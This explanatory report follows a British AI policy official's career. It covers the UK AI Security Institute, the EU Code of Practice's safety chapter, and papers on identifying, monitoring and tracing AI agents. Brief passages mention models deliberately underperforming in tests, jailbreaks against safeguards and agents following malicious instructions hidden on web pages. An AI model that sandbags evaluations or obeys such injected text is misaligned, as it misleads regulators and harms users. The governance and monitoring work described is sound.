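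Leung and Ilott answered that the tests give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Leung also argued that a body that represents the public should make such decisions, and that only governments have the legitimacy to do so. These are good arguments for having the institute, but they do not solve the problem of enforcement, because the government must also be willing and legally able to act on its findings.

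Labour seemed to accept this. Before the 2024 election it promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and by November 2024 the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung called the plan critical to giving the institute the necessary "power and independence". The binding rules had not reached Parliament by January 2025. In October 2026, as calls for regulation grew louder, Taylor (2026) still asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was fit for purpose.

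Another complaint is secrecy, since the institute often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. Its staff cite security and the companies' intellectual property, and Ilott and Leung say that the results often contain sensitive material. This is a convincing reason to withhold the details of, for example, a test involving biological weapons, but a less convincing one for not telling the public whether the institute found a serious problem and whether the company fixed it before release. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests have made any model safer.

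MPs raised a related concern about conflicts of interest. Munby told the committee that she had gone through every line of Hogarth's investments with him. He would sell the relevant holdings at their value on the day of his appointment, so he could not profit from the job. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, pointed out that the public would have to take the department's word for it. Munby agreed that this was how the government's process usually worked. Donelan argued that anyone who understood frontier AI well enough to be useful would have some conflicts. That is probably right, but it strengthens the case for publishing how officials resolve them.

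### Changes since 2025

On 14 February 2025 the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the second of the four areas in the founding paper. Adam Beaumont later served as interim director and returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026. De Zoete succeeded him that August, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair.

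The institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, whose *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that DSIT's functions would go to other departments. AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services would move to the Cabinet Office with the institute, and a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to Hogarth's, would lead the overall strategy from the prime minister's office. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister but also puts safety testing back in the same department as the promotion of AI in government. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027, and that the institute saw no reliable proof that current safety methods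 would work on more powerful systems.

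## Rajkumar's work and public statements since August 2024

On 5 August 2024 Rajkumar announced on X that he had left the civil service. In the post, which UKTN reported, he listed the institute, the AI Safety Summit and the AI Research Resource among the things he had spent two years creating. He wrote that there was "lots left to do" and that he would "continue to work on advancing global progress in AI", but did not say where.

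Two senior colleagues replied publicly. Clifford wrote that few people deserved more credit for Britain's "enormous strides in state capacity in AI". Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". These were farewells to a former colleague rather than careful assessments of his contribution, and neither named a particular decision or piece of work. Still, Hogarth went further than in his 2023 progress report by crediting Rajkumar with helping to bring about the institute itself.

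### Vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice

Rajkumar's next known role was in Brussels. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

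Rajkumar was one of the 13. He and Daniel Privitera, another AI policy specialist, were vice-chairs of the working group on technical risk mitigation, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Two other groups covered risk assessment and companies' internal governance. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter. They wrote in July 2025 that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier, so Rajkumar took the job within about two months of announcing his departure.

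His Oxford biography describes him as "a Vice-Chair leading the drafting" of the Code, which is accurate but equally true of his fellow vice-chairs. The Code's measures on safeguards and security are closest to his group's subject, but no known document shows who drafted which clause.

### How the chapter applies to one model

The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU. The final text is on *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial site run by Alexander Zacherl, another vice-chair. For example, suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to finish a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

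The company first needs a framework, a document explaining how it will measure and limit risks. For its main risks, the framework must define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A cyber tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release.

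Next the company lists the risks, which must include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. In this case, one scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to attack hospitals.

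Then it tests the model. The testing rules address a problem Rajkumar had met with Codex, where a poor prompt made a capable model look hopeless. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the gang in the scenario would. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should get a version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest that 20 business days or more is enough for most tests.

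Qualified outsiders must test the model as well. The company can skip this only if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified testers and failed to appoint any. This commitment is stronger than what the British institute got from its agreements with the companies. The Code is voluntary too, but a company that has signed it can't choose for each model whether to have outside testers.

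The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a probability or as a rating such as "moderate".

It also has to put safeguards in place. For the cyber model, it could train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask, or limit access at first to vetted security firms. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks.

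A separate commitment covers security, mostly against theft of the model weights. The company must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects, though the required minimum does not explicitly include foreign intelligence services. It must encrypt the weights, register every copy and restrict access, or protect them equally well in other ways. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since there would be little point in guarding it.

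Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is not, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Otherwise, it can release the model, but it must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining the decision. The report must state what would invalidate the reasoning and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. It is normally due by the day of release, though the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

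The company's duties continue after release. For its most capable models it must generally update the report every six months. It must also give suitable outside researchers free access, and can't normally delay their publications by more than 30 business days. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
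|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The main weakness is that the company defines acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. A company with lenient risk tiers could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. But it would have to explain its reasoning in writing to a regulator that receives similar reports from its competitors, which makes an unusually lax standard easier to spot. The public would see less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

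### What the drafters asked of the Commission

When the Commission published the Code, the nine chairs and vice-chairs issued a joint statement. They called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and used most of the rest of the statement to list what the Commission still had to do.

Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The drafters had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or give companies a quick way to show that a model was not at the frontier. Otherwise, rules designed for a company like OpenAI could heavily burden a much smaller one whose model is years behind.

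They also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel and more work with other governments. They wanted a foresight unit too, because it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI and work out what it meant for the regulator.

They supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They described Britain's institute as the model for recruitment, citing its headhunters, trips to California, higher pay and fast hiring. They noted that it had attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no regulation to enforce. Rajkumar had seen the start of that effort from inside DSIT, so he may have contributed this passage, but the institute's hiring was well known by 2025 and any of the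 nine could have suggested it.

### Signatories, objections and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not listed.

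Meta had publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission argues that a company that signs gets more legal certainty and less paperwork than one that proves compliance in its own way. Both have a point, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, but under its own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that thinks the Code is too demanding can decline to sign, but it must still obey the Act.

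The drafters' worry about scope is a different kind of objection, which signing does not resolve. The Code also had support in the European Parliament. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reported that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the Parliament's working group on the Act, found it timely and practical.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable the Commission announced with the Code, the AI Office could enforce them for new models from August 2026 and for existing models from August 2027. If that timetable has held, as of December 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for new models for only about four months, too short a time to judge how well the system works. The signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

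### Papers on AI agents and technical governance

Rajkumar also co-wrote four papers on governing AI between January 2024 and January 2025. The first three appeared before he announced that he had left government, so they did not come out of his time at Oxford or in Brussels. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had led the 2023 paper on agentic systems, was lead author of three of the four. Rajkumar's individual contribution to the papers is unknown.

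The earliest is *Visibility into AI Agents*, from January 2024. By "visibility" the authors mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They assess three ways of getting it:

- identifiers, which show that an agent is involved in an interaction and can carry details about it
- real-time monitoring, which can catch a problem while the agent is still working
- activity logs, which investigators can examine afterwards

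These are easiest to apply when one company runs the agent for everyone. If people run agents on their own machines, no such company exists, and the paper discusses what suppliers of hardware and software services could do instead. That would give those suppliers a lot of power. The paper covers this danger and the threat to privacy, since a complete log of an assistant's work could be a very detailed record of its user's life.

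In *IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the first of the three measures. They proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone dealing with it. They compared this with aircraft IDs, which can identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. An investigator may need information about the particular plane to trace an accident, and about the others to check whether they have the same fault. They thought IDs would be most useful where a system could have a large impact, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people.

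In the broader *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, from July 2024, Reuel, Bucknall and more than 30 others catalogued unresolved technical questions that make it harder to govern AI well. They argued that technical work could show where intervention is needed, test whether a proposed measure would work, and provide ways to enforce it. For example, a secure way to examine a model closely without handing over its weights would have made the Taskforce's talks with the companies much easier.

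Only *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) came out after Rajkumar left government. It argues that, besides making each agent behave well, society needs shared systems outside the agents, much as the web relies on HTTPS for secure connections. These systems would link actions to the agents and people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

Some of this thinking also appears in the Code, whose examples of possible safeguards include "model identifications", special communication protocols for agents and tools for monitoring incidents. Companies do not have to use these particular safeguards. Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of another working group, co-wrote all four papers, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is not public who added these examples.

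### How an agent's ID could work, and fail

Suppose a bakery's AI agent contacts a flour mill to place a €400 order. Under the *IDs for AI Systems* proposal, the agent could present an ID for that session. The mill's software would look up the ID and find which company runs the agent, whether it has any safety certificates and whom to contact if something goes wrong. If the system also recorded that the bakery had authorised purchases of up to €500, the mill could accept the order with some confidence.

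If the agent malfunctions and sends the same order 40 times, the mill can report the ID to the company running the agent, which can stop that session without shutting down other customers' agents. If the bakery disputes the bill, an investigator knows which logs to request.

A fraudster might copy the bakery's ID, so the mill needs a way to check that it belongs to the agent presenting it. The information could also be out of date. For example, a certificate for the underlying model may mean little once someone has connected the agent to new tools. Even a genuine ID doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent could still follow malicious instructions hidden on a web page. But if something goes wrong, the mill can use it to find out who is responsible for the agent.

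The hardest case is an agent with no ID. The mill could refuse to deal with it, but that would also shut out honest customers whose agents have no ID, and a criminal might be able to pass the agent off as a human. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace such agents. An investigator plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company supplying the AI model searches its records for the canary to find the account responsible.

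Simple canaries made of unusual words worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to evade them. To counter evasion, the researchers built canaries out of meaning instead of exact wording, so that they survive paraphrasing and are difficult to remove without making the agent worse at its task. This method has an advantage over IDs because it does not require every agent to register in advance. But it depends on a supplier with records to search, so it would presumably fail if the criminal ran a downloaded model on a private computer.

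Progress since the papers has been uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which cites the infrastructure paper, says that systems for identifying agents and shaping their interactions are growing in importance, but those for detecting and repairing harm are less mature. For the mill, tracing a bad order may therefore become practical sooner than preventing or undoing one.

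### Public statements and present position

Little evidence of Rajkumar's personal views has come to light. His farewell post is the only dated public statement found in his name alone, and it contains no policy argument beyond a general wish to advance "global progress in AI". Talks, interviews or other posts may well exist. The Cambridge student page mentions his interest in AI policy but does not set out any positions.

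The joint works are better evidence, but they show only the positions he was willing to endorse publicly. He supported the Code and the drafters' request for a larger AI Office, and he co-wrote proposals for identifying agents. None of this shows whether he thinks Britain should give its institute legal powers, or whether he would have preferred a stricter Code.

His current job is also unclear. The Oxford biography describes him as a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a Cambridge PhD candidate and a vice-chair for the Code. It is undated, but it uses the institute's 2025 name and describes the Code as still being drafted, so it was probably written or updated between February and July 2025. He may still hold the fellowship, but no dated source found so far confirms his post in 2026.
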